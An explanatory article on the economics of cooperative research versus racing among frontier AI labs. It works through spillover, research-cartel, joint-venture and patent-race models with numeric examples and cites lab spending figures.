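# Research joint ventures and cooperative research as alternatives to racing in frontier AI

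## What is cooperative research, and how could it change the speed of a technology?

In cooperative research, several independent organisations share the costs, findings or direction of their work. Competing firms sometimes do this, as American chipmakers did in the SEMATECH consortium. In artificial intelligence, the idea concerns frontier labs, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability. For now, these labs do most of their research separately.

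Frontier AI companies spend heavily on research. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, on research and everything else, against revenue of $13 billion, according to Financial Times figures reported in Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to its share prospectus, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated that at least $5.93 billion of that went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. The two companies sell similar products and keep many of their methods secret, so they very probably spend some of this money discovering the same things separately.

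Doing the research once and sharing it would save money, but might not bring the technology any sooner. Competition leads labs to duplicate research, but is also part of why each lab spends so much on it. Cooperation could therefore lower or raise research spending. Katz and Ordover (1990), in *R&D Cooperation and Competition*, argue that firms that decide together may do less research if one firm's research harms its competitors. They call the popular case, that cooperation brings both more research and more efficient research, "simple-minded". *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) gives an example in which cooperating firms can spend more, contrary to the expectation that they would spend less because they duplicate less.

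### Four terms

A spillover is the share of one firm's research results that benefits a rival without payment. Economists write it as β, which runs from 0 (nothing reaches the rival) to 1 (everything does). If a firm's research cuts its own production cost by $10 a unit and its rival's by $4, β is 0.4. Katz and Ordover distinguish spillovers during the race, when a firm sees how its rival got past some stage and follows, from spillovers after the race, when the product is on sale and others can copy it.

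Duplication is research that repeats another team's past or current work and adds no new findings. If two labs each spend a month learning that the same change to a training recipe fails, they have duplicated each other's work. Teams with the same goal don't necessarily duplicate each other's work, because they may try different methods and learn different things.

Business stealing is the part of a firm's gain from innovation that its rivals lose. If a new model earns its maker $10 billion, but $7 billion of that comes from customers who would otherwise have paid a competitor, the industry gains only $3 billion.

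Appropriability is the share of an innovation's value that its maker keeps. If a method is worth $100 million in total to its users, and the inventor earns $20 million from it before imitators catch up, its appropriability is one fifth. The economist Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, added a qualification that matters in a close race. If a rival would have made the same invention six months later, the first firm's contribution to society is six months of earlier use, and it may well earn much more than that earlier use is worth.

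A lab's incentive to do research can be weaker or stronger than is best for society. Spillovers weaken it because others get part of the benefit for free, while business stealing strengthens it because part of the lab's gain is what its rivals lose. Cooperation can change both effects in different ways, depending on the form it takes.

### Forms of cooperation, from loosest to tightest

| Form | What the members share | Who sets the amount of research | Do they still compete for customers? |
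|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Findings, with anyone who reads them | Each firm | Yes |
| Patent pool | Licences to their patents, on common terms and often for outsiders too | Each firm | Yes |
| Research joint venture | Research results, and usually costs | Each firm, or the members together | Yes |
| Research cartel | Possibly nothing | The members together, to maximise joint profit | Yes |
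| Pooled project | Computing power ("compute"), staff and findings | One joint governing body | Possibly |
| Merger | Everything | One firm | No |
| Common rule on pace | No research | Each firm, within the limit | Yes |

Publication and patent pools mostly involve findings that already exist, whereas the members of a research joint venture make their agreement before anyone knows whether the research will succeed. Adams and Link (2017) describe such ventures broadly, as projects that combine the research resources of different firms. Katz and Ordover give as examples a separate company that the parents own together, a consortium with a broad programme of basic research, and a startup that the market leaders jointly fund.

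*Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (Kamien, Muller and Zang, 1992) distinguishes joint ventures, in which firms share their findings, from cartels, in which they set their research budgets together. Firms can do either without the other. In the paper's model, firms that share results but set their own budgets produce less technological improvement than they would without a venture.

In AI, a pooled project would put the compute, staff and findings of several frontier labs or states under one joint body. The members might still sell separate products built on the shared research. Firms that merge, by contrast, stop competing with each other in both research and the market.

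The table includes a common rule on pace only because people confuse it with the other arrangements. Such a rule limits how fast every lab may go, but the labs otherwise stay separate and keep their secrets. The 2026 calls for pacing, which means deliberately advancing AI capabilities more slowly than is technically possible, mainly concern such rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would pace only together with the whole industry. The economics of cartels may explain why a lab would take that position. Katz and Ordover point out that firms which cut back their research to slow an industry down benefit every competitor that stays out, so participants want as many firms as possible to join.

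AI companies can cooperate on safety without sharing research on capabilities. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, use "cooperate" to mean that each company develops its systems responsibly on the understanding that the others will too. They propose joint work on common research and engineering problems as a way to build that understanding.

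### Three meanings of "faster"

The claim that cooperation speeds up a technology can mean that firms spend more on research, that each dollar of research yields more progress, or that a given capability arrives earlier. Any one of these can be true without the others. People who ask whether a race brings powerful AI sooner usually care about the third.

An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a new capability requires 60 findings and each finding costs $1 billion. Two labs each spend $10 billion a year and keep everything secret. Each must make all 60 findings itself, so both reach the capability after six years, having spent $120 billion in total. Now suppose they pool their work and, no longer fearing a rival, cut their joint budget from $20 billion a year to $15 billion. They make 15 findings a year without duplication and reach the capability after four years, having spent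 $60 billion. Although they spend a quarter less each year, they make twice as much progress per dollar and reach the capability two years sooner.

How much time the pool saves depends on how far the labs cut their combined spending. With a joint budget of $10 billion a year, the pool takes six years, the same as the labs working separately, and with $6 billion it takes ten. The gain also depends on how much the labs were already learning from each other. If each separate lab had picked up one useful finding from its rival, free, for every two it made itself, it would have collected 15 a year and arrived in four years without a pool.

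"Arrival" needs a fixed target, such as a model that can do some stated job. Askell and colleagues suggest that AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead of one another rather than reach a particular endpoint. It would still be possible to ask when the industry will reach a given milestone. But a lab in a perpetual race has a reason to keep spending after each success, so an agreement that removed that reason would still matter long after the first milestone.

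### Five channels from cooperation to speed

Less duplication raises progress per dollar. The members run each experiment once and can assign it to the member best at it. They may spend the savings on further research or keep them. The technology arrives sooner as long as they cut the budget by less than the waste they removed.

Katz and Ordover explain why firms, even ones that do not compete, can fail to avoid duplicate research by having one firm do the work and license the result to the other. A firm that waits for the other to succeed has no bargaining power afterwards, and can be charged nearly everything the licence is worth to it. Both firms foresee this, so both do the research, although one programme would have served them equally well. An agreement made in advance, such as a joint venture, settles the price before either firm has a bargaining advantage. Such agreements may be hard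 to sustain, however. *Optimal Technology Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of R&D* models the choice to share as a balance between rivalry, duplication and speed. In its basic result, firms share less as they get closer to the product market, though the pattern can reverse, for instance when two firms sharing a market would earn little. If firms behave as the basic result predicts, cooperation would remove duplication mainly in early research, which is probably not where a lab with a model close to release spends most.

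Research spending rises when labs are paid for spillovers, the benefits their findings bring to others. A lab that works alone ignores these benefits. If the others commit money before the research begins, research that was not worth doing for one lab becomes worth doing for the group. But if firms agree to share findings and not costs, each may do less research because its discoveries will help its competitor. In an extreme case described by Katz and Ordover, two firms sell an identical product and compete only on price. Any cost saving that both receive goes to their customers through lower prices, so neither firm has a reason to look for it.

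Firms that decide together how much research to do tend to spend less on it, because they stop counting customers won from each other as a gain. The more similar their products are, the stronger this effect is. It is the effect of cooperation that worries antitrust economists most. In 2003 and 2004 the US Federal Trade Commission reviewed the merger of Genzyme and Novazyme, the only two firms pursuing enzyme replacement therapies for the rare Pompe disease. It decided not to challenge the merger, and its chairman cited the lack of any established general link between competition and innovation. Shapiro thought economists knew enough to presume that such a merger would reduce innovation. Before the merger, each firm had an incentive to open the new market first, and the second to succeed could still have won sales with a sufficiently better treatment. The merger removed both incentives. Shapiro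 would have put the burden on the firms to show that they could innovate better together or would keep more of the value of their inventions. His concern seems to apply quite well to frontier labs that sell close substitutes, at least when their cooperation includes deciding together how much research to do.

Cooperation can delay a technology if it reduces the number of parallel paths, which are different technical approaches to one goal pursued at the same time. In the example above, everybody knew where the 60 findings lay. When nobody knows which approach will work, a second team on a different approach raises the chance that at least one succeeds. A joint project that backs only one approach spends less, so it can look efficient until that approach fails. But cooperation can also increase variety. Separate rivals may all choose the approach that looks best, and Katz and Ordover note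 that cooperating firms can coordinate to give the industry a more varied set of projects. Whether a joint body would keep funding approaches that most of its members doubt depends on how it is governed, and theory gives little help with that.

Cooperative research makes a technology arrive sooner, or makes it possible at all, when it gives firms a scale that none could reach alone. Together, several firms can pay for an experiment too large for any one of them, spread the risk of failure, and combine laboratories or people that they could not easily buy or hire. This argument is weaker where outside investors will fund a single firm. Shapiro thinks modern capital markets have greatly weakened the old claim that only large established firms can finance research.

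The frontier labs are a mixed case. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (2026) reports, from a presentation seen by the Financial Times, that OpenAI alone plans to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. A company that can carry out such a plan hardly needs partners to reach a large scale. But the same projections show OpenAI spending $278 billion more than it takes in, which investors would have to supply. Compute is also limited. Anthropic's prospectus, according to Tom's Hardware, describes customer demand that exceeds the compute available. Labs that pooled their compute would have no more chips in total, but they could run a larger single experiment than any of them can run now if they took chips from other uses.

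## When do firms that cooperate on research do more of it than rivals?

Firms that decide jointly how much research to do will do more than rivals if each firm's findings help the others more than its success hurts their sales, and less if the reverse is true. In 1988, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin put both effects into a model simple enough to solve by hand. Solving it shows how much of a firm's research must leak to its rival before cooperation raises research instead of lowering it.

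### Two firms that lower their costs

Two firms make the same product. Buyers pay a price of a − bQ, where Q is the firms' total output, so the price starts at a and falls by b for every unit sold. Before any research, each unit costs A to make. If firm 1 does an amount of research x₁ and firm 2 does x₂, firm 1's unit cost falls to

A − x₁ − βx₂

and firm 2's falls to A − x₂ − βx₁. One unit of research is thus a dollar off the firm's own unit cost, and β is the spillover. An amount of research x costs γx²/2, where a higher γ means more expensive research. Because x is squared, twice as much research costs four times as much.

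The firms first choose how much research to do, then how much to produce. Economists call this second stage Cournot competition. Each firm looks ahead to the production stage when it chooses its research, so the model is solved backwards, starting with production.

Once the research is over, each firm picks the output that earns it the most, given what the other produces. For firm 1 this is

q₁ = ((a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂) / 3b

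Cutting firm 1's unit cost by a dollar adds 2 to the numerator of its output formula. Cutting its rival's unit cost by a dollar subtracts 1, because the rival then sells more and pushes the price down. Research by firm 1 that cuts its own unit cost by a dollar also cuts firm 2's by β dollars, so it adds 2 − β to the numerator. The same research by firm 2 cuts firm 1's unit cost by β dollars and firm 2's by a dollar, so it adds 2β − 1. Before research costs, firm 1's profit is b times the square of its output, so whatever raises its output also raises this profit.

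Now go back to the choice of research. A firm on its own adds research until the next bit costs as much as it brings in, and it counts only the effect on its own sales, 2 − β. When both firms do this, each chooses

x = (a − A)(2 − β) / (4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β))

The members of a research cartel, who maximise joint profit, also count the effect of each firm's research on its partner. The weight becomes (2 − β) + (2β − 1), or 1 + β, and each firm chooses

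x = (a − A)(1 + β) / (4.5bγ − (1 + β)²)

The cartel does more research than the rivals if 1 + β is greater than 2 − β, which means β must be above 1/2. Above that level, a firm's partner gains more from the leaked research than it loses from facing a stronger competitor, so the cartel does more research. The partner loses on balance if less than half leaks, and the cartel then does less. At exactly half, each firm's research leaves the other's profit unchanged, so cooperation doesn't affect how much research they do. The size of the market and the cost of research affect how much research the firms do, but not this threshold.

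Suppose a − A = 100, b = 1, γ = 2 and the spillover is low, at β = 0.2. Each rival does 180/6.84, or 26.3, units of research and gets a fifth of the other's free, so its unit cost falls by 31.6. In a cartel, each firm does 120/7.56, or 15.9, units, and its unit cost falls by only 19.0, about 40% less. The firms still have good reason to form the cartel, because it raises each one's profit from 1,231 to 1,323. If β is 0.8 instead, rivals again lower their unit costs by 31.6, but firms in a cartel lower theirs by 56.3.

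If the two firms merged instead, with β at 0.2, they would lower their unit cost by 22.0, slightly more than the cartel does, because without competition they keep more of the gain from each improvement. But their total output would be 61 units, compared with 79 for the cartel and 88 for the rivals. The 1988 paper mistakenly ranked the merger above independent rivals for research when spillovers are small. In an erratum, *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) reversed that ranking and found that merged firms do more research than rivals only if β is above about 0.41.

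### Sharing results without sharing control

In this model, a research cartel changes who decides how much research to do, but not the spillover, β. Real agreements often change the spillover too. In their erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin expect β to be higher between members of an agreement than between rivals, and to reach 1 in integrated laboratories, where everyone learns everything. They also expect more to leak from basic research than from the development of a specific product, and more where products are standardised.

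Firms can make either change without the other, so Kamien and colleagues compare four arrangements. The results below come from applying the formulas above to the example, with β = 0.2 for firms that do not share and β = 1 for firms that do.

| Arrangement | Spillover β | Who sets research | Fall in each firm's unit cost | Research spending per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rivals | 0.2 | Each firm | 31.6 | 693 |
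| Research cartel without sharing | 0.2 | The firms together | 19.0 | 252 |
| Joint venture with separate budgets | 1 | Each firm | 28.6 | 204 |
| Joint venture with a joint budget | 1 | The firms together | 80.0 | 1,600 |

(The initial unit cost A must be at least 80, or costs could not fall that far.)

Firms that share all their research but set their own budgets make about 10% less progress than firms that keep their research secret, while spending about 70% less. Each firm knows that its research will help its competitor as much as itself, so it does 14.3 units of research instead of 26.3. Sharing makes up for most of this cut because each firm also benefits from all the research the other does.

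Kamien and colleagues found this loss of progress whether firms compete in quantities or in prices, and they also found that buyers pay more. Katz (1986), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*, had reached a similar result for firms that agree to license their inventions to each other without royalties. Such an agreement makes research more efficient but lowers innovation, however many firms join.

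A joint budget removes the problem, because the firms count what each discovery is worth to both of them. Kamien and colleagues found that a venture that shares results and sets research jointly brings the largest total gain to buyers and producers when firms compete on quantity, and in most cases when they compete on price. But Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, found that several competing ventures can lead to lower prices than a single industry-wide one, and that when they do, two is the best number.

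Cost sharing could partly substitute for a joint budget. *Katz (1986)* (2016), a set of reading notes on Katz's paper, derives the result that firms can end up doing more research if they pay part of each other's research bills but learn no more from each other than before. When all the firms in an industry share their results fully, the best arrangement for them is to split the costs equally, which gives each firm reason to do the amount of research that maximises their joint profit. So if the aim is to get more research done, an agreement to share only findings is a weaker design than one that also shares the cost of experiments.

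### Do shared results add up?

The figure of 80 in the table assumes, in the joint venture's favour, that the two firms never find the same thing. Each firm cuts its own cost by 40 and shares its findings, and the model adds the two 40s together. If half of each firm's results repeat the other's, full sharing gives each firm only half as much new knowledge, as if β were 0.5. Its cost then falls by 33.3, barely more than the 31.6 for rivals. A joint body could avoid the overlap by assigning different work to each laboratory, but firms that only exchange their findings at the end cannot.

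The assumption also makes two laboratories look better than one. In the example, two laboratories that spend 1,600 each and share everything lower costs by 80. One laboratory with the whole 3,200 would lower them by only 56.6, because each further improvement inside a laboratory costs more than the last. Splitting a laboratory in two would therefore raise its productivity by 41%. *On additive spillovers and returns to scale in R&D* (Amir, Jin and Troege, 2008) proposes that in a sensible model, a given budget should lower costs more in one laboratory than in two separate ones with ordinary leaks between them. The 1988 model generally fails this test when spillovers are large. Two laboratories can be worth more than one if they try different ideas, but the model doesn't include that possibility.

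In Kamien and colleagues' 1992 model, research effort leaks between firms (an input spillover), whereas in the 1988 model finished results leak (an output spillover). If two firms in the 1992 model each spend 100 and share everything, each gets what a single firm would get from spending 200, with diminishing returns applying to the whole 200. Amir (2000) compared the two models in *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers* and found that they conflict, fully or partly, on key conclusions and on policy. He doubts that the 1988 model is valid for large spillovers. That doubt is serious because the model's case for cooperation is strongest when spillovers are large.

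*Dynamic efficiency of Cournot and Bertrand competition with cooperative R&D* (Hinloopen and Vandekerckhove, 2008) describes an odd consequence of Amir's comparison. If a firm has already done a lot of research and its rival has done none, the firm may do better to give its next euro of research money to the rival and wait for the results to leak back. The paper adds that empirical studies typically find spillovers during the research process, which favours the input version.

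In the example, it matters a good deal whether spending or results leak between firms. If spending leaks instead, with the same market and the same cost of research for a firm that learns nothing from its rival, independent rivals lower their unit costs by 25.0, a research cartel by 15.4, a joint venture with separate budgets by 12.5 and a joint venture with a joint budget by 28.6. The joint-budget venture still achieves the largest reduction, but it is now 14% larger than the independent rivals' reduction, down from more than twice as large when results leaked. The venture with separate budgets was close behind the rivals in that case and now achieves half their reduction. The threshold for a research cartel remains at β = 1/2.

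Each firm in the joint venture with a joint budget spends 408, against 521 for each rival, yet the venture makes 14% more progress. If nothing leaked between the rivals, cooperation would halve total spending but bring no extra progress, because the rivals and the joint venture would both lower their costs by 28.6. The results are more favourable to cooperation in *The gains from cooperative R&D with a concave technology and spillovers* (Lambertini and Rossini, 2004), which models a venture as one laboratory with two owners. There, the venture is better for profits and for buyers than separate research at every level of spillover. Across all these models, a venture with a joint budget fairly consistently gets more out of each dollar, but the results differ on how much further the technology advances.

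### How closely the firms compete

The one-half threshold applies to two firms that sell identical products. According to Katz, industry-wide agreements tend to benefit society when competition in the product market is weak, when findings would leak even without an agreement, when the members can share a great deal, and when the agreement covers basic research rather than development.

Hinloopen and Vandekerckhove quantify the effect of competition using θ, the similarity of two products, which runs from 0 for products with separate customers to 1 for identical ones. If the firms compete in quantities, a rival's research helps a firm on balance when the spillover β is above θ/2. This threshold is the familiar one half for identical products and one quarter when θ = 0.5. When the markets are wholly separate, any spillover is enough for cooperation to raise research.

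Price competition is harsher than quantity competition, because a firm whose costs fall cuts its price and forces its rival to do the same. The threshold becomes θ/(2 − θ²). At θ = 0.5 this is 0.29, not much higher than under quantity competition. At θ = 0.9 it is 0.76, compared with 0.45 under quantity competition. For identical products it reaches 1, so no spillover can make a cartel do more research than rivals. If two frontier labs compete on price and customers treat their models as nearly interchangeable, a joint research budget without further sharing would produce more research than rivalry only if the labs already learned most of each other's findings. The threshold would be considerably lower if customers saw the products as quite different. A later section covers the evidence on how much labs learn from each other.

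### Choosing what to try

In all the models so far, firms choose only how much research to do, and more research always means more progress. In Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler's *Research Joint Ventures* (2024), firms choose which projects to fund. There are many possible projects, some more expensive than others. Exactly one will work, but nobody knows which, so funding more projects raises the chance of finding it.

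Two rivals both fund the cheap projects, duplicating the work. Only one funds each of the more expensive projects, because being the second firm to have an innovation is worth less than being the only one. Neither funds the most expensive projects. A joint venture funds each project once, gives any innovation to both members, and stops when the next project would cost more than their combined gain from it. Whether it funds more projects than the rivals did depends on what innovation is worth to the firms with and without the venture.

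Suppose that each firm earns $10 million with the old technology, $14 million if both have the new one, and $17 million if it alone has it. A firm competing with its rival would gain $7 million from being the only innovator. The two members of a joint venture would gain $4 million each, or $8 million together, so the venture will fund projects that neither firm would fund alone. Brunner and colleagues call competition soft when, as here, a firm gains more from improving together with its rival than from keeping the rival from catching up. Under soft competition, a joint venture raises the chance of innovation even if no knowledge leaks between rivals.

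In an example with intense competition, each firm earns $12 million if both have the new technology, $20 million if it alone has it and $6 million if only its rival has it. A sole innovator gains $10 million, while the two firms in a venture gain only $4 million between them, so the venture tries fewer projects than rivals would. Leaks can reverse this by making it harder to stay the only innovator. In this example, the venture raises the chance of innovation only if a rival would have obtained the new technology anyway more than three times in four. If the products are identical and the firms compete only on price, no amount of leakage is enough.

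This disagrees with the 80 in the earlier table, where a venture easily beat rivals even though their products were identical and the spillover was low. In Brunner and colleagues' model, quantity competition between two identical products never counts as soft. The difference probably arises because the 1988 model adds one firm's results to the other's. When only one project can work, a second copy of the answer adds nothing. The project-choice model seems to deserve more weight for a lab looking for one particular breakthrough, and the adding-up models for research made of many small, separate improvements.

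A shortage of money can also lead cooperating firms to do more research than rivals. In the main version of the model, each firm has a limited budget and pays interest on anything beyond it. A venture that stops duplicating cheap projects can use the savings to fund new ones instead of borrowing. Even without soft competition or leaks, this raises the chance of innovation if borrowing is expensive enough and the members' own funds are large enough. When two firms sell identical products and compete on quantity, the interest rate must exceed I/(2α + I), where I is the size of the cost reduction and α is the gap between the highest price anyone would pay and the unit cost. With α = 100, an improvement of 10 requires a rate above 4.8% and an improvement of 50 requires a rate above 20%. A shortage of money therefore favours joint work on modest improvements in large markets over joint work on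 large improvements.

When the venture raises the chance of innovation in this way, total research spending falls, so lower spending does not show that the venture slowed the technology down. Brunner and colleagues note that the budget can also represent researchers' time or laboratory capacity, which a firm can expand only at a higher cost. On that reading, the result could apply to labs short of computing power, though nobody has fitted the model to them.

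Firms do not always choose the research ventures that help innovation. Under soft competition, a venture raises both the members' profits and the chance of innovation. When competition is slightly stronger, firms may profit from a venture that lowers the chance of innovation, because they save more on research than they lose in the market. Under intense competition, they may turn down a venture that would make innovation more likely.

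### Time, luck and other people

These models don't represent how long research takes. Firms do research once and then sell, so a larger fall in cost or a higher chance of success stands in for earlier success. This works if a round of research takes the same time under every arrangement, but committees and contracts may slow joint ventures down. A separate line of theory, on races for a single prize, gives each firm a chance of success at every moment and can be used to calculate the expected time of the first success.

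The 1988 model has no uncertainty, so a firm that pays for 26.3 units of research gets exactly 26.3. Brunner and colleagues include uncertainty about which project will work, but resolve it in a single draw. Erkal and Minehart's work on technology sharing, described earlier, is closer to how real laboratories operate because projects take several uncertain stages and firms can decide again after each. The two firms in the 1988 and 2024 models also start out equal, although a leading lab has less to learn from a partner than a lagging one does. Brunner and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out such differences, along with governance and the cost of setting up a venture.

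Harm to outsiders is a larger omission for AI. Katz and Ordover note that firms in a partial agreement ignore how their decisions affect buyers and the competitors who did not join. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's welfare measure counts buyers and producers but no one else. By that measure, rivals do too little research. In the example with β = 0.2, they achieve a cost reduction of 31.6, while the best is 56.3. If faster research imposes risks on people who neither sell nor buy the product, the best amount is lower than 56.3 and may be lower than 31.6. The research cartel could then be the best arrangement for welfare, even though it ranks last in the table for progress.

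## Does racing waste research, and would one joint team arrive sooner?

Rivals racing for a single prize spend more on research than they would if they shared the profits, so they tend to succeed earlier. Economists can use models of such races to calculate how much more productive a joint team would have to be to succeed as early.

### A race for one prize

Loury (1979), in *Market structure and innovation*, modelled identical firms competing to make the same invention. Each firm buys a success rate, the chance per unit of time that its project succeeds, given that it has not yet succeeded. A firm with a success rate of 0.5 a year waits two years on average. If two such firms work independently, their rates add, and the average wait for the first success is one year. The first firm to succeed takes the whole prize.

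Loury's firms pay for all their research at the start. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, a reformulation with the same main title, had them pay as they go until somebody wins, which is closer to how a lab pays for staff and compute. Leaving out any fixed cost, a firm then expects to earn

(Vh − x) / (h + a + r)

where V is the prize, x is the firm's spending per period, h is the success rate that this spending buys, a is the combined success rate of its rivals, and r is the discount rate, which measures how much less the firm values money that comes later. A higher a always lowers the firm's profit, because a rival is then more likely to win first. Each firm imposes this loss on the others when it spends more, and ignores it when choosing its own budget.

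In both versions, the firms together spend more than would maximise their joint profit, and the invention comes earlier when more firms compete. When a new competitor enters, each firm does less research in the version where it pays at the start, and more in the version where it pays as it goes.

### How much better must a joint team be?

Suppose the prize is 1, the discount rate is 0.1 and a team's success rate is the square root of its spending, so it must spend four times as much to double its success rate. If two rivals each choose the most profitable success rate given the other's, both choose the same rate h, which satisfies 3h² − 0.8h − 0.1 = 0. That rate is about 0.36, so the expected wait until one of them succeeds is about 1.4 periods.

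For a joint owner of both teams, the equation is h² + 0.1h − 0.05 = 0. The owner chooses a rate of 0.18 for each team and waits 2.8 periods, twice as long as the rivals. It spends a quarter as much per period but for twice as long, so it spends half as much in total. Its expected profit is 0.64, compared with 0.56 for the two rivals combined. If it closed one team, the wait would rise to 4.3 periods.

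Suppose the two teams share their findings and get a higher success rate from the same spending. If the rate rises by 50%, the joint owner waits 1.7 periods. The rate must rise by 82% to match the race's waiting time, and the joint owner then spends only 30% as much per period as the rivals do.

Removing duplication would rarely produce a gain that large. Two teams doing identical work could at most double their combined output by dividing the work between them. If success depends on the amount of distinct work, a gain of 82% would require about 90% of each team's work to repeat the other's. If less of the work overlaps, the rest of the gain would have to come from something else, such as one team's findings making the other's experiments more productive.

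The required gain is much smaller under other assumptions. Each row below changes one feature of the example.

| Example | Wait in a race | Wait after two teams join, with no gain in productivity | Gain needed to match the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, discount rate 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 82% |
| The loser gets a fifth of the prize | 2.1 | 2.8 | 29% |
| The discount rate is 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 22% |
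| A third, equal firm stays outside | 0.8 | 1.0 | 21% |

When the loser gets something, rivals have less to gain from winning and don't race as hard, while the joint owner's total prize doesn't change. A higher discount rate makes a joint owner hurry too. An outside competitor has the same effect, because the competitor's success rate (a) and the discount rate (r) enter the profit formula only as a sum. A joint owner facing a competitor with a success rate of 0.4 therefore behaves as if its discount rate were 0.4 higher.

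Frontier labs seem closer to the lower rows than to the first row, because a lab that comes second can still sell its model and a pool would probably not include every serious competitor. If so, a joint project wouldn't need an extraordinary productivity gain to keep up with a race.

The example also assumes that the joint owner sets both budgets. Silipo and Weiss (2001), in *Cooperation and Competition in R&D with Uncertainty and Spillovers*, considered a joint laboratory that removes duplication but lets each member decide how much to contribute. Its members do more research than they would as rivals only if spillovers between them as rivals would have exceeded a certain level.

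### Is the race too fast?

A race that is too fast for the firms may still be too slow for society. In the two-firm example, the race runs at the best speed for society if the invention is worth 3.3 times as much to society as the prize is to the winner, and too slowly if the invention is worth more than that. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that competition in research can push innovation past the social optimum, and that firms may work too fast while taking too few risks. These calculations, too, leave out harm to outsiders, which a later section adds.

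Competition can also send research in the wrong direction. According to *On the Direction of Innovation*, each researcher who joins a popular line of work lowers its value to the researchers already there, and popular lines aren't necessarily the most valuable ones. Merging firms would not simply correct this. *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) found that a merger reduces the variety of projects as well as the duplication.

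The main result, that rivalry raises total research, depends on the model's assumptions about firms. In Sah and Stiglitz's *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, the market funds the same number of projects, with the same effort on each, however many firms there are. This could happen if each firm runs several projects and an extra success adds profit only when every other project fails, including the firm's own. Merging two firms would then leave total research unchanged.

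The evidence for racing is also mixed. *Racing To Invest?* examined drug discovery, where one would expect firms to respond to each other's spending. After controlling for outside events that affected all the firms, it found only a weak correlation between their research investments and concluded that the data do not support a simple tit-for-tat race. If firms respond that weakly to each other, a joint venture would probably lower their spending by less than the race model predicts.

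The simple models leave out what a firm has already learned, so in them a lab that has worked on a problem for five years has the same chance of success tomorrow as one that starts today and spends as much. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, let knowledge build up and found that, under some conditions, the firm that is behind tries to catch up. Members of a pool can also combine what they already know on the first day, a benefit that the example above leaves out.

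### The duplication parameter

Growth economists describe the waste from many people doing research at once with a single number, the duplication parameter λ. In the form that Charles Jones introduced in 1995, the pace of new discoveries is proportional to

(research input)^λ × (stock of past discoveries)^φ

where φ describes whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. If λ is 1, doubling the number of equally good researchers doubles the pace. If λ is 0.75, it raises the pace by 68%, and if λ is 0.5, by 41%. Growth models commonly use values between about one half and one.

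Data on long-run growth cannot easily separate λ from φ. In Jones's equation, technology that grows at a steady rate grows λ/(1 − φ) times as fast as research input. Suppose research input grows by 4% a year and technology by 2%, so this ratio is one half. One explanation is that there is no duplication (λ = 1) but discoveries are becoming harder to make (φ = −1). Another is that duplication is severe (λ = 0.5) and past discoveries make new ones neither easier nor harder (φ = 0). Both explanations fit the growth rates equally well, so a modeller has to choose between them on other grounds.

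Suppose two equal labs pool their research, a λ below 1 comes entirely from overlap between them, and pooling ends that overlap. With the same total budget, the pool would be 41% faster than the separate labs if λ is 0.5, and 19% faster if λ is 0.75. It would still arrive sooner if it kept more than 71% of the combined budget when λ is 0.5, or more than 84% when λ is 0.75. With five equal labs, those thresholds fall to 45% and 67% respectively, because there is more overlap to remove.

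These are upper limits on what ending duplication can achieve, because λ may be below 1 for other reasons too. Later recruits may be less able, or some experiments may have to wait until others finish, and a pool would have the same problems. If λ stays low after labs pool their work, though, cutting the budget slows research less than proportionally. At λ = 0.5, a pool that halves research input slows down by 29%.

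### Dead ends that nobody reports

Secrecy causes waste that the simple race models do not include. A firm that discovers that an approach doesn't work can move on without telling its rivals, who may keep trying it. Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, modelled two firms that start on a risky line of research, which leads to either a large prize or a dead end, and can switch to a safe line with a smaller prize. A firm that reaches the dead end switches and keeps its finding secret, because its rival would otherwise switch too and compete for the smaller prize.

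This harms the rival in two ways. The rival may waste time on an approach that the first firm has already found hopeless, or abandon a good approach too early because it takes the first firm's silence as bad news.

Akcigit and Liu illustrate this with numbers based on drug research. The risky line has about a 17% chance of being good. Each month, the stronger firm has a 6.5% chance of finding out whether it is, and the weaker firm has a 2.6% chance. If neither has announced anything after 36 months, the weaker firm puts the chance that the line is good below 6% and leaves. But the stronger firm may not have found the answer yet.

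With secrecy, the two firms spend an average of 14.9 years of work and $499 million on risky lines for each successful drug. If they shared everything they learned and acted in their joint interest, they would need 11 years of work and $382 million. These years are the sum of both firms' time, so the calendar time is shorter. Secrecy costs the firms 12–13% of the most they could earn together. The loss is 12% even if the safe line earns only a dollar more than it costs, because a firm keeps quiet if silence gives it even the smallest advantage.

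On these figures, sharing dead ends raises the number of successful drugs per dollar of risky research by about 31%. That is far below the 82% that a joint owner of two rival teams needed in the race example, but slightly above what the owner needed in the table's other three rows. The comparison is rough because the firms in Akcigit and Liu's model cannot change how fast they work. Their numbers also come from a simple calibration to industry reports, so they don't measure how much real drug companies waste.

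Firms could avoid some of this waste without a joint laboratory. Akcigit and Liu describe a central body that collects regular payments from the firms and rewards any firm that reports a dead end. In their model, the right payments lead firms to report dead ends at once and to choose the research that is best for them as a group. Akcigit and Liu do not claim that the scheme is practical, because the payments depend on details of the model and the firms must be able to prove that an approach failed. A failed training experiment might be hard to verify, because a rival could suspect that the lab ran it badly.

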